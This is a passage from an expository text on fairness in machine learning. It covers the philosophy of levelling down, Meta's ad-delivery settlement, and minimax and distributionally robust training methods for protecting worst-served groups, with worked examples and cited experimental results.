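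$$\min_h R(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_s(h) \le \gamma_{\max} \text{ for every group } s.$$

Setting the cap on group error to its lowest achievable value selects a minimax model, with ties broken by average error. A looser cap gives more weight to the average. Among the five models, a cap of 25% selects Model 5, and a cap of 30% selects Model 1. A fixed minimum standard is closer to sufficientarianism than to maximin, because it gives no reason to improve results for a group that already meets it.

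A developer also has to check the errors that the constraint leaves out. A model can achieve perfect recall by predicting cancer for every patient, or a false positive rate of zero by predicting that no defendant will reoffend. On COMPAS, the most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 37% for one group. Forcing the rate to zero for every group raised the overall error to 44%, whereas allowing a rate of up to 5% kept the error to 39%. False alarms also do harm, such as unnecessary surgery after cancer screening, so the right minimum depends on how each kind of error affects people.

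### Levelling down in Meta's advertising

In 2022, Meta and the US Department of Justice settled allegations of discrimination in housing advertisements. Meta agreed to bring the audience for each ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it, by race and by sex. It measures the remaining difference as half the sum of the absolute gaps in each group's share. If men and women are each half of the eligible audience but receive 40% and 60% of the views, the difference is 10%. The difference by sex must be below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views.

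The settlement allows the total audience to shrink. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, also note that the settlement counts views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced.

They tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical ads, each for 24 hours with a budget of $20. The ads were for products such as insurance and education, but one in each pair was labelled as a housing ad, which switched the system on. The system succeeded by the settlement's measure. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the estimated difference was always above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But the average number of people reached fell by 9.8%, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%.

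Meta's ordinary system showed an ad for a hair product disproportionately to Black users and women. Both groups lost reach in four of the six pairs for this ad. The two ads in a pair went to separate audiences to keep them from competing, so chance differences could explain some of these losses. Six pairs is also a small sample, so the average over all 36 is more reliable.

Imana and colleagues then tried splitting each $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, the equal split reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. The losses were therefore avoidable and came from the way Meta pursued balance.

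### Parfit's objection

These findings count against parity only if levelling down is a mistake. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that it is. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, uses the name *telic egalitarians* for people who believe that it is bad in itself if some are worse off than others. His levelling-down objection to them has two premises and a conclusion:

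1. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it makes an outcome better in at least one respect, even when some people lose and nobody gains.
2. An outcome can't be better in any respect if it is better for nobody.
3. So inequality is not bad in itself.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin illustrates the objection with a world in which half the people are blind. Blinding the rest would make everyone equal, but most people find it abominable to say that this would improve the world in even one respect.

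The objection does not apply to everyone who values equality. Those whom Parfit calls *deontic egalitarians* object to inequality because someone acted wrongly in producing it. They can say that a hospital wrongs its Black patients by buying a system that neglects them, without thinking that equality has value when it helps no one. They also think an inequality is not unjust if nothing can be done about it. If group B's loan repayments are harder to predict whatever data the lender could obtain, they would consider the gap in error rates unfortunate but not unjust.

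Kuppler and colleagues, cited in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, defend strict equality of errors because they see no obvious reason why some people should deserve or need a higher chance of a wrong prediction. But in the loan example, B's applicants have a higher error rate because their outcomes are less predictable, not because anyone claims they deserve more errors. Adding errors for A does not make B's outcomes easier to predict.

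### Equality as one value among several

Most egalitarians care about more than equality. Parfit calls them *pluralists*, and compares a world where everyone has a well-being of 150 with two unequal ones. If half the people would have 199 and the other half 200, most pluralists would prefer the unequal world, because everyone is much better off and the inequality is slight. If half would have 101 and the other half 200, most would prefer the equal world, although its average is slightly lower. Pluralists can therefore say that blinding the sighted to make everyone equal would be far worse overall.

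Parfit (2012) replies that the objection is about whether levelling down is better in any way at all, and a theory can be wrong about that even if its overall verdicts are right. Temkin accepts the implication and rejects premise 2. He thinks that undeserved inequality is unfair, and that unfairness is bad even if removing it benefits no one. Premise 2 would also rule out other ideals, such as the idea that people should fare as well as they deserve. Many people think an outcome is worse in one respect if a cruel man prospers, even if it is worse for nobody.

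Temkin adds that the Pareto principle gets much of its appeal from premise 2. Arneson (2014) defends the principle on different grounds, arguing that if someone's life could be improved without making anyone else worse off, leaving it unimproved is unfair to that person, even if the improvement would increase inequality. But Arneson concedes that this argument assumes equality has no value in itself, so it will not persuade a committed egalitarian.

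A developer does not need to settle this dispute. Pluralists who think levelling down is always worse overall will never choose a dominated model, whatever they think of premise 2, so they have no reason to accept the equal-error model on COMPAS. Their concern for equality can still affect the choice between efficient models. It might favour Model 2 over Model 5, because the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups is 10 points instead of 14. The method of Tanji and colleagues fits this view better than a strict parity constraint, which requires equality however much accuracy is lost.

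### Stigma and standing

*Relational egalitarians* care about whether people can live together as equals, and object to inequality when it produces servility, arrogance or contempt. Parfit's example of a divided world helps distinguish this view from telic egalitarianism, which holds that inequality is bad in itself. Half the world's people have a welfare level of 100 and half have 200, and neither half knows that the other exists. Someone who sees nothing wrong with this probably objects to what inequality does to relations between people, not to inequality itself.

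Relational concerns can count for or against levelling down. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), the US Supreme Court reasoned that unequal treatment stigmatises people as well as denying them benefits, so withdrawing a benefit from everyone can be a remedy. But when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them. Everyone lost access equally, but the city had shown Black residents that it would rather have no pools than shared ones. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* uses this case to argue that levelling down can deepen the insult.

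The reply is strongest when an error is demeaning. If a photo service attaches insulting labels to pictures of one group, it is right to switch off those labels for everyone, even though other users lose a feature that worked for them. Strictly speaking, this is not levelling down, because the insulted group gains something that accuracy doesn't measure. The reply is weak in cancer screening, because patients rarely know the error rates for other groups, and missing a cancer in a white patient does not improve the standing of Black patients.

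### Levelling down as pressure

Making everyone worse off temporarily can also help bring about something better. While Oregon's courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, Benton County stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone. Supporters of same-sex marriage welcomed this because it put all couples in the same position and added to the pressure for change. Similarly, a developer could make a product worse for its largest group of customers, so that the company can't profit from the product until it works for everyone.

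Benton County's decision was public and temporary, and it had a clear aim. Parity software usually lowers a group's accuracy without an announcement, a clear aim or a plan to restore it. Delaying a model's release would apply the same pressure more openly. The argument is therefore strongest for decisions about whether to release a product that people can do without for a while, such as a voice assistant. It is weak for a diagnostic system already in use, where the campaign would harm patients.

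To create lasting pressure on companies, a regulator would do better to set a minimum standard of service for every group than to limit the gap between groups. A company can satisfy a limit on the gap by serving some people less well, as Meta's system did in some of the tests.

### Competition for scarce places

When people compete, accuracy for one group can harm another. Suppose a firm has 10 jobs, and 10 strong candidates apply from each of groups A and B. A screening model identifies 9 of the strong candidates from A but only 5 from B, and it never classifies a weak candidate as strong. The firm fills its jobs by lottery among the 14 candidates the model identifies. A strong candidate from A then has a 64% chance of a job, compared with 36% for a strong candidate from B.

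If the developer lowers the model's recall for A until it recognises only 5 of A's strong candidates, the firm hires all 10 candidates the model recognises across both groups, and every strong candidate has a 50% chance of being hired. If the developer instead improves the model until it recognises 9 from each group, there are 18 candidates for the 10 jobs, and the chance is again 50%. Levelling down is as good for B as levelling up, and the firm hires 10 strong candidates either way.

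This is the strongest reply, and it doesn't assume that equality is good in itself. Members of group B get a better chance of a job, although the model is no more accurate for them. The no-harm condition permits the change because A's loss comes with a gain for a worse-off group. Under maximin, the developer should also make the change if they measure utility by the chance of a job. The dominance proof still holds for error rates, but the candidates care about getting a job rather than about error rates.

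The reply applies to university places, jobs and loans from a fixed budget, and it can apply to medicine. If a clinic can scan only a certain number of high-risk patients, moving some white patients to "low risk" frees scans for Black patients whose cancers it would otherwise miss. But *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* points out that a classifier usually has no information about the number of places, so equalising its rates does not by itself transfer any. Lowering one group's rate helps another group only if the institution gives that other group the freed places. In four of the six tests of the hair-product ad, Meta's system reached fewer people in both groups, so neither group received what the other lost.

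## Training a model for its worst-served group

A developer who knows which group each training example comes from can search directly for a minimax model. The finished model doesn't need a person's group as an input, which is useful in lending and insurance, where the law may forbid using it.

Most methods change the weight given to each group's risk. Ordinary training weights each group by its share of the data, but the same software can minimise any other weighted average of the group risks, $\sum_s \lambda_s R_s(h)$. Giving one group more weight lowers its risk or leaves it unchanged. The hard part is finding the weights that make the highest group risk as low as possible.

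### A game between a learner and a regulator

In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana and colleagues find these weights with an algorithm called MinimaxFair. It works like a game between two parts of one program: a *learner*, which makes the weighted average of the group risks as low as it can, and a *regulator*, which changes the weights to push that average up. The weights start at the groups' shares of the data. Each round has two steps:

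- The learner trains the model $h_t$ with the lowest weighted average risk under the current weights.
- The regulator multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta_t R_s(h_t)}$, where the step size $\eta_t$ is about $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$.

The weight of the group with the highest risk therefore grows fastest. The algorithm returns all the models it has trained, and each prediction comes from one of them, picked at random.

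To see one update, suppose the learner can choose only among the five invented models. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it picks Model 1. The step size in the first round is 1. The last column rescales the weights to add up to 1.

| | Old weight | Error under Model 1 | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.700 | 0.06 | 1.062 | 0.671 |
| Group B | 0.200 | 0.14 | 1.150 | 0.208 |
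| Group C | 0.100 | 0.30 | 1.350 | 0.122 |

This change is too small to affect the learner's choice, and the learner picks Model 1 for the first 14 rounds. By round 15 the weights are about 0.48, 0.22 and 0.30, and the learner switches to Model 5. In round 50 it switches to Model 2, because group B's weight has overtaken group A's, and it keeps that model from then on. After 112 rounds, group C's average error over all the chosen models is 23%, one percentage point above its lowest error under any of the five models.

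Diana and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the worst-group risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value after

$$T = \frac{\ln K}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds, where $K$ is the number of groups and losses lie between 0 and 1. With three groups and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 5,500 rounds, each of which is a complete training run. Extra groups add little, since 100 groups need about 23,000 rounds, but halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number. The formula covers the hardest cases, so many problems need far fewer rounds, as the example did.

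To prove this, let $\gamma$ be the lowest worst-group risk that any available model achieves. A model that achieves it has no group risk above $\gamma$, so its weighted average risk is at most $\gamma$ for any weights. The learner does at least as well in every round, so its weighted average is also at most $\gamma$. The regulator's rule for updating the weights guarantees that, over the whole game, this average falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of what the regulator would have got by putting all the weight on any single group from the start. Every group's average risk over the game is therefore at most $\gamma + \varepsilon$.

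MinimaxFair also has a practical advantage over algorithms that enforce equal errors, because its weights are always positive. Those algorithms may need negative weights, which reward the model for mistakes on a well-served group. Negative weights can turn an easy training problem, such as linear regression, into one that standard methods can't solve.

### A cap on each group's error

MinimaxFair pays no attention to average risk. Diana and colleagues' relaxed version solves the capped problem from the previous section, with a cap $\gamma$ on every group's risk. The regulator now adds a penalty $\lambda_s$ to each group's ordinary weight $\pi_s$. The penalties start at zero, and after each round

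$$\lambda_s \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda_s + \eta_t\,(R_s(h_t) - \gamma)\right).$$

With a cap of 25%, group C is 5 points over the limit under Model 1, so its penalty rises from 0 to 0.05 in the first round. The penalties for A and B stay at zero. After nine rounds, C's penalty is large enough for the learner to switch to Model 5. That brings C under the cap, so the penalty shrinks until the learner returns to Model 1.

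The long-run result is a mixture that uses Model 1 for three eighths of predictions and Model 5 for the rest, which puts group C's error exactly at the 25% cap. Its average accuracy is 88.9%, compared with 88.2% for Model 5, the best single model under the cap. Model 5 alone gives group C a 22% error, and randomising lets the developer use the remaining three percentage points.

The guarantee for this version is much weaker. With three groups and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula requires about 250 billion rounds, so a developer has to stop much earlier and check whether the result meets the cap. To find a sensible range of caps, Diana and colleagues run MinimaxFair first. The worst-group risk it reaches is the lowest cap that any model can meet, and the worst-group risk of ordinary training is the highest cap worth considering.

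### Searching among efficient models

Martinez and colleagues approach the problem through Pareto efficiency. Any model that minimises a weighted average of the groups' risks, with positive weights, is efficient. They show that, under certain conditions, every efficient model also minimises a weighted average for some choice of weights. The developer can then search over weights to look for the efficient model with the lowest worst-group risk.

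The conditions are that the loss is convex and that, for any two available models, a model whose predictions lie between theirs is also available. Without them, weighting the groups' errors can miss the model with the lowest worst-group error. Suppose a developer has only three models, with errors for two groups of (10%, 30%), (30%, 10%) and (22%, 22%). The third is efficient and has the lowest worst-group error, but no choice of weights selects it, because one of the first two always has a weighted average of 20% or less. If the developer can mix models, an even mixture of the first two gives both groups an error of 20%, which is better than the third model's 22%. Martinez and colleagues argue that large neural networks roughly meet the second condition, since they can approximate almost any function.

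The same analysis shows when groups are in conflict at all. For squared error, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, a group's risk is

$$R_s(h) = R_s^{\min} + \text{the average over the group of } (p_s(x) - h(x))^2.$$

Here $p_s(x)$ is the true probability of the outcome for members of group $s$ with input $x$, and $R_s^{\min}$ is the risk that remains even if the model predicts that probability exactly. In the earlier loan example, the chance of repayment is 80% in the large group and 20% in the small one. A model trained in the ordinary way predicts 74%, which gives a risk of 0.164 for the large group and 0.452 for the small one. With equal weights, the model predicts 50%, and both risks are 0.25. No other prediction has a lower worst-group risk.

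The conflict between groups disappears if the same input implies the same outcome probability in every group, or if a person's group can be determined from the inputs. Every group then reaches its minimum risk however the groups are weighted, so a developer who finds a large conflict has a reason to look for better inputs before accepting a loss for any group.

Martinez and colleagues find the weights with an algorithm called APStar (Approximate Projection onto Star Sets). It trains a model, finds the groups whose risk is at least as high as the lowest worst-group risk so far, and moves the weights towards an equal split among those groups. With the setting used in the experiments, the first step moves the weights halfway. If the algorithm starts from Model 1 with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the new weights are 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55, and Model 5 already has the lowest weighted error. The steps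 get smaller for as long as the worst-group risk does not improve.

APStar returns a single model instead of a random mixture, and it needed fewer steps than a method like MinimaxFair's in simulations with three groups. But Martinez and colleagues have no complete proof that it always finds the answer, and they note that it could cycle without reaching it in unusual cases.

### The hospital result

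This method's most striking result comes from the Boston intensive-care notes that the same researchers had used in *Fairness With Minimal Harm*. They divided patients into the same eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. The table gives percentage accuracy on patients held out from training.

| Training method | All patients | Average of the eight groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
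| Ordinary | 89.5 | 61.9 | 19.0 |
| Equal sampling from each group | 79.4 | 77.5 | 66.8 |
| Minimax Pareto (APStar) | 76.2 | 78.3 | 72.6 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by more than 50 points, while average accuracy fell by 13. The groups are defined partly by outcome, so accuracy for a group of patients who died is the model's recall for that group. Only 11.4% of the patients died, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would be right 88.6% of the time but have a worst-group accuracy of zero. The ordinary model's average accuracy was only slightly higher than that program's.

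Most of the improvement therefore comes from predicting death more often. The ordinary model again did well for survivors and badly for patients who died, and the differences by age and ethnicity within each outcome were much smaller. Sampling equally from the eight groups, without searching for better weights, achieved almost nine tenths of the gain in worst-group accuracy. APStar raised worst-group accuracy by another 5.8 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points.

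Some of the comparisons with other fairness methods are also uneven. Two of these methods reached worst-group accuracies of only 32.0% and 25.1%, but the researchers gave them groups based only on age and ethnicity, so neither method was set up to correct the low recall.

*Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) helps to explain the pattern. It studies groups defined by both a personal attribute and the true outcome, and proves that at the optimum at least one group from each outcome ties for the highest error, unless the best classifier gives everyone the same answer. If only patients who died had the highest error, predicting death slightly more often would lower it, until some group of survivors did equally badly. A version of the hospital model trained with a different loss came close to such a tie, with an accuracy of 71.3% for older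 nonwhite patients who survived and 73.2% for those who died.

When the groups are demographic, the gains are often small. Martinez and colleagues used US census data to predict income for four groups defined by sex and ethnicity. Worst-group accuracy was 80.6% with ordinary logistic regression and 80.9% with a minimax neural network, which is a smaller difference than the variation between repeated runs. In skin lesion data, they found no significant disparity by age or race, so they used the seven diagnoses as the groups. Accuracy on the rarest diagnosis rose from 2.6% to 69.6%, while accuracy on the most common, ordinary moles, fell from 93.7% to 64.1%.

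These experiments show that minimax training can correct the neglect of rare outcomes, but they provide much weaker evidence that it closes gaps between demographic groups.

A hospital that wants higher recall may not need to retrain its model. Shah and colleagues show that if the only groups are people with and without the outcome, the best classifier can be made by changing the predicted probability at which the existing model gives a positive answer. For more complicated groups, they adapt an existing network without changing its internal description of the inputs. Their method needs only the averages, variances and correlations of that description within each group, so it can work when the training data are private. On a standard data set of toxic comments, it significantly reduced error for the worst-served groups.

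### Small groups and random predictions

The guarantees so far concern risk on the training data. For new people, the accuracy of an estimate depends on how many members of their group are in the data. If $\hat{R}_s(h)$ is the training error and $n_s$ the number of examples from group $s$, Diana and colleagues show that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat{R}_s(h) - R_s(h)| \le O\left(\sqrt{\frac{d \ln n_s + \ln(1/\delta)}{n_s}}\right),$$

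where $d$ measures how flexible the models are. A minimax developer cares about the highest group risk, so the smallest group largely determines how reliable the whole result is.

Even after a model is finished, its error rate for a small group is hard to measure. If it is wrong for 22% of a sample of 100 people, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 10,000 people, it is less than 1 point. In the hospital data, younger nonwhite patients who died were 0.4% of the total, and an ordinary model's accuracy for them had a standard deviation of 9.3 points across five splits of the data. A regulator that responds to such figures may give a group extra weight only because the sample happened to overstate the group's error.

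With enough data, the gap between training and held-out error is modest. On the Seoul bicycle data, where each season had a few thousand examples, the two errors were almost identical. On a larger data set of network connections, the highest group error was 0.22% in training and 0.29% on held-out data, although a different group was worst off.

Another difficulty is that MinimaxFair returns a random mixture of models. Two applicants with identical records can get different decisions because the program drew different models for them, and a group's error rate is an average over these draws. This may be hard to defend to someone refused a loan. There is no easy remedy for a yes-or-no classifier, but when the loss is convex, as in linear regression, a developer can average the models' predictions. Everyone with the same record then gets the same prediction, and no group's risk is higher than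 under the mixture.

Classification also violates the proof's assumption that the learner finds the best model in every round. When developers train on a smoother loss than the error rate, such as the log loss of logistic regression, the guarantee applies only to that loss. Diana and colleagues call their algorithm a principled heuristic in this setting, which includes their COMPAS comparison. On data from a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, the trade-off between average and worst-group performance looked similar whether measured by the smoother loss or the error rate, but other data sets may differ.

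### Why large networks needed something simpler

Large neural networks create a harder problem, because they can memorise their training data, which leaves the regulator almost no errors to respond to.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues presented *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst possible mixture of known groups. That mixture consists entirely of the worst-served group, so the aim is the same as minimax fairness. The algorithm updates the group weights and the network a little after each small batch of examples, instead of training a complete model in each round.

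With normal training settings, group DRO helped large networks little, and they still failed on new members of some groups. The researchers got better results when they limited memorisation, either by stopping training early or by strongly penalising large parameters. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was then 10 to 40 percentage points higher than that of ordinary training on two image tasks and one language task, and average accuracy stayed high.

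Later results cast doubt on whether the adjustable weights were necessary. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found that discarding examples from large groups, or giving small groups more weight from the start, matched more elaborate methods on the usual benchmarks. They also found that group labels mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training them.

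The hospital result fits this finding, since equal sampling produced most of the gain there too. A developer with group labels should therefore try balancing first, and hold out enough labelled examples from every group to compare the results. However, cutting every group to the size of the smallest can throw away most of the data. Balancing also can't produce the minimax model when a group's high error comes from something other than its size.

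### Recent work

Some recent research improves the optimisation itself. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Shen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2026) gives a guarantee for the last model trained rather than for an average over all rounds, which removes the need for a random mixture. If the learner and the regulator only react to each other, they can circle the solution without reaching it. In the paper's method, both take a trial step, see how the situation would change, and use that information to take the real step from where they started. The algorithm also sets its own step sizes.

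The method found a very precise solution in about four to five seconds on two artificial problems, one with 10 groups of 200 people and one with 20. The researchers also tried earlier methods, most of which failed because the numbers grew too large for the computer. The guarantee requires a convex loss, so it doesn't extend to large neural networks. The researchers did not test the method on real people's data.

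Other researchers drop the assumption that people's data stay the same after a developer releases a model. Applicants may take out extra loans to improve a credit score without becoming more likely to repay, or pay a tutor to raise a test result without becoming better prepared for university. Some groups can afford this more easily than others.

Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose original score is at least 600. Members of group A can raise their scores by up to 60 points, and members of group B by up to 20. A cutoff of 660 is exactly right for A but wrongly rejects people in B with original scores from 600 to 639. If A is the larger group and scores are evenly spread, 660 also gives the lowest average error. The minimax cutoff is 640, which wrongly approves people in A with original scores from 580 to 599 and wrongly rejects people in B with original scores from 600 to 619.

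Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian develop algorithms for this problem in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024). When the costs of changing one's data are simple enough in form, their method tries every relevant combination of cutoffs, one for each group's cost function. This is practical only for a few groups, because with 1,000 applicants there are about a billion combinations for three groups and a million times as many for five.

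For more general costs, the method again uses the game between a learner and a regulator, but the developer must draw a single model from the random mixture and publish it before applicants respond. If applicants respond to the mixture as a whole, its error is no longer the average of the separate models' errors, and the usual proof fails. Publishing first also means that everyone faces the same model, which answers part of the objection to random decisions.

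In tests on real data, a simple version of this approach had a lower worst-group error than methods that ignored strategic behaviour. But the developer has to know how hard it is for each group to change its data. A lender that underestimates how hard it is for group B to raise a score will set the cutoff too high, and most of the people it wrongly rejects will be from group B, which has fewer resources.

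## Protecting groups that the data do not name

The training methods in the previous section require a group label for each example, but developers often have none. Lahoti and colleagues cite European data protection law, which sets extra conditions on collecting such information, and a US rule that generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex. Cai and colleagues add that hospitals must remove protected information from patient records before pooling them, and that the race or gender of a speech recogniser's users may be unknown. Developers may also not know in advance which groups a model will serve badly.

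One workaround is to guess each person's group from other data, such as a postcode. According to *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), such guesses often introduce bias and legal problems, and getting the real data through a trusted third party is hard in practice. Other methods try to protect every group above a certain size without identifying any of them. The best known comes from Hashimoto and colleagues, who designed it for services that users can leave if the service works poorly for them.

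### How a small difference in size grows

In their model, $N_s^{(t)}$ is the number of users from group $s$ in round $t$, and the next round's number is

$$N_s^{(t+1)} = N_s^{(t)}\,\nu(R_s(h_t)) + b_s.$$

Here $\nu$ is the share of users who stay, which falls as the group's risk rises, and $b_s$ is the number of new users. Suppose 1,000 people join each of two groups every round, and users leave at a rate equal to the model's error for their group. A group with a 10% error rate levels off at 10,000 users, and a group with a 50% error rate levels off at 2,000. The second group then supplies a sixth of the data, although it attracts half of the new users.

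In Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, one of two equal groups almost disappeared. A simpler example shows how quickly such a gap can grow. Suppose a service must choose one setting for everyone, and one group wants −1 while the other wants 1. The loss is the squared distance from what a user wants, and a group with risk $R$ keeps a share $e^{-R}$ of its users. With equal groups, ordinary training chooses 0, which gives both a risk of 1. If one group becomes slightly larger, training moves the setting towards its preference and more of its members stay. The difference in size grows by about 10% in the next round, and it keeps growing until the setting suits one group exactly. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that an equal start is unstable whenever helping one group harms the other enough and users respond strongly to the harm.

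*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a similar loop in a simulated platform with 495 users in one group and 505 in the other. Users in the first group have a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation, compared with 50% in the second. Users who receive none leave, and those who remain influence who joins, so the second group comes to dominate.

*Stay or Stray* (2026) gives conditions under which a recommender avoids this loop and eventually keeps all the users in both groups. Roughly, the groups' data must differ enough for the system to tell the groups apart and serve each one well. This fits Martinez and colleagues' finding that groups' interests do not conflict when the inputs reveal which group each person belongs to.

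Hashimoto and colleagues link the problem to Rawls's argument that people willingly support institutions that work for the worst-off. In their setting, users withdraw support by leaving, so a service that keeps risk low for its worst-off group should also retain its smaller groups.

### A bound that covers every large enough group

Their method is a form of distributionally robust optimisation. It considers many ways of reweighting the data and minimises the average loss under the worst of them. The distance between the reweighted data and the original is the average of $(w-1)^2$, where $w$ is a person's new weight and 1 is the original weight.

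A group with a share $\alpha$ of the data is one such reweighting, in which its members have a weight of $1/\alpha$ and everyone else has a weight of zero. For a group of up to half the data, no weight differs from 1 by more than $1/\alpha - 1$, so the distance is at most $(1/\alpha-1)^2$. Every group with at least this share therefore satisfies

$$R_s(h) \le \max_{Q \,:\, D(Q,P) \le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h)], \qquad r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right)^2,$$

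where $P$ is the original distribution, $Q$ a reweighted one, $D$ the distance between them and $\ell$ the loss. A developer who makes the right-hand side small has limited the risk of every such group. The only information needed is a lower limit on the smallest group's share.

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the radius $r$ is 16, which is larger than necessary. When a fifth of the people have a weight of 5 and the rest have a weight of 0, the exact distance is only 0.2 × (5 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 1)² = 4. A radius of 16 also protects sets of people as small as 6% of the data, so the method is more cautious than the developer asked for.

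The worst reweighting gives extra weight to people with high losses. Finding it is equivalent to choosing a threshold $\eta$ and training the model to minimise the average of

$$\big(\max(0,\; \ell(h) - \eta)\big)^2.$$

Losses below the threshold contribute nothing. With a threshold of 0.5, a loss of 0.3 contributes 0, a loss of 0.7 contributes 0.04 and a loss of 1.5 contributes 1. The developer tries several thresholds and keeps the one that gives the lowest bound.

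In the simulation with two initially equal groups, the robust method kept accuracy at about 80% for the group that ordinary training had failed. Accuracy for the smaller group was still 75% when that group supplied 1% of the data. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that no group's share falls below $\alpha$ if every group's risk stays low enough in each round. The required level depends on how users respond to errors, which a developer rarely knows.

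### The autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues then recruited 1,000 people online to test the method on a text autocomplete system. The training data were 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. They trained ten systems, five with each method, on mixtures that were 10% to 90% African-American English.

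Each participant retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with help from one system, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the number of users would change over time. For the African-American English tweets, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for the other dialect.

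This evidence covers people's experience as well as a model's loss, which is rare in this field. But participants copied other people's tweets instead of writing their own, the researchers assigned them to a dialect regardless of how they spoke, and nobody left a real service. Participants' comments suggest that they cared more about help with slang than with common words, so the training loss did not quite match what they valued.

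### The worst fraction of the data

*Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses a more direct bound. If every group in a data set of $N$ people has at least $\alpha N$ members, no group's average loss can exceed the average of the $\alpha N$ highest losses. A developer can therefore train the model to lower that average. This bound is always at least as tight as Hashimoto and colleagues' bound.

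To estimate $\alpha$ without recording anyone's group, Li and colleagues suggest *randomised response*. To find the share of women, for example, each person flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails. If a share $\beta$ answers "female", the estimate is $\alpha = 2\beta - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so if 35% answer "female", an estimated 20% are women. Nobody can be sure that a particular answer is true, but the added randomness makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is too wide for a very small group.

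Their training method also weights examples differently. A high loss may come from an example the model can't learn from, so the method gives an example more weight if fitting it would also lower the worst losses. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent on four data sets. The methods without group labels received the smallest group's true share of the data, which ranged from 2.7% to 9.5%.

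| Method | Group labels in training | Census income | Law school | COMPAS | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashimoto and colleagues | No | 69.7 | 56.1 | 47.7 | 45.9 |
| Average of the highest losses | No | 69.9 | 57.1 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| Li and colleagues | No | 79.8 | 77.4 | 64.6 | 91.1 |
| Martinez and colleagues | Yes | 81.2 | 78.7 | 63.9 | 91.6 |

Li and colleagues' method scored within 1.5 points of the method that used group labels, and slightly above it on COMPAS. Their comparison leaves out ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much any of the methods improved on it. Hashimoto and colleagues' method did worse because the group shares were small. On the census data, a share of 4.8% gives a radius of nearly 400, so training can concentrate on a few people.

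Both bounds are also loose when high losses are spread across groups. Among 1,000 users, Model 1 from the earlier example makes 100 mistakes: 42 in group A, 28 in B and 30 in C. With the right-or-wrong loss and $\alpha = 0.1$, these 100 people are the worst-off tenth, with an average loss of 1, and most of them are not in the worst-served group. The other four models each make more than 100 mistakes, so their worst-off tenth also has an average loss of 1, and the bound doesn't distinguish between the five models. A smoother loss removes the tie, but training may still concentrate on the hardest cases in group A.

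### Errors that form a pattern

Lahoti and colleagues narrow the search to groups that a simple rule can describe. In their method, *adversarially reweighted learning* (ARL), a second model called the adversary looks for regions of the data where the main model makes large errors. It uses each person's features and true outcome, so it might find that the errors cluster among people with low values of one feature and a positive outcome. For each person $i$ it produces a score $f_i$ between 0 and 1, and the person's weight in training is

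$$w_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j},$$

where $n$ is the number of people. Everyone keeps a weight of at least 1, and the average weight is 2. The two models take turns: the adversary raises the weighted loss by changing the weights, and the main model lowers it. On small data sets, a linear adversary worked best. It can raise the weight of a broad region but can't single out scattered errors.

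The table gives the worst-served group's AUC, in percent, on census income data (Adult), law school data (LSAC) and COMPAS. For Hashimoto and colleagues' method, it uses the version tuned for overall AUC, which did better than the version tuned as they recommended.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Hashimoto and colleagues | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 86.7 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| LSAC | 79.0 | 68.3 | 79.8 |
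| COMPAS | 67.4 | 61.6 | 65.8 |

ARL helped the worst-served group a little on two data sets and hurt it on the third. The smallest group gained on all three, by 6.7 points on Adult and about 1 point on the others. Overall AUC rose by about 1 point on Adult and LSAC and fell by half a point on COMPAS. On Adult and LSAC, ARL also did better for the worst-served group than giving small groups more weight, a method that requires group labels. On LSAC, that method did worse than ordinary training.

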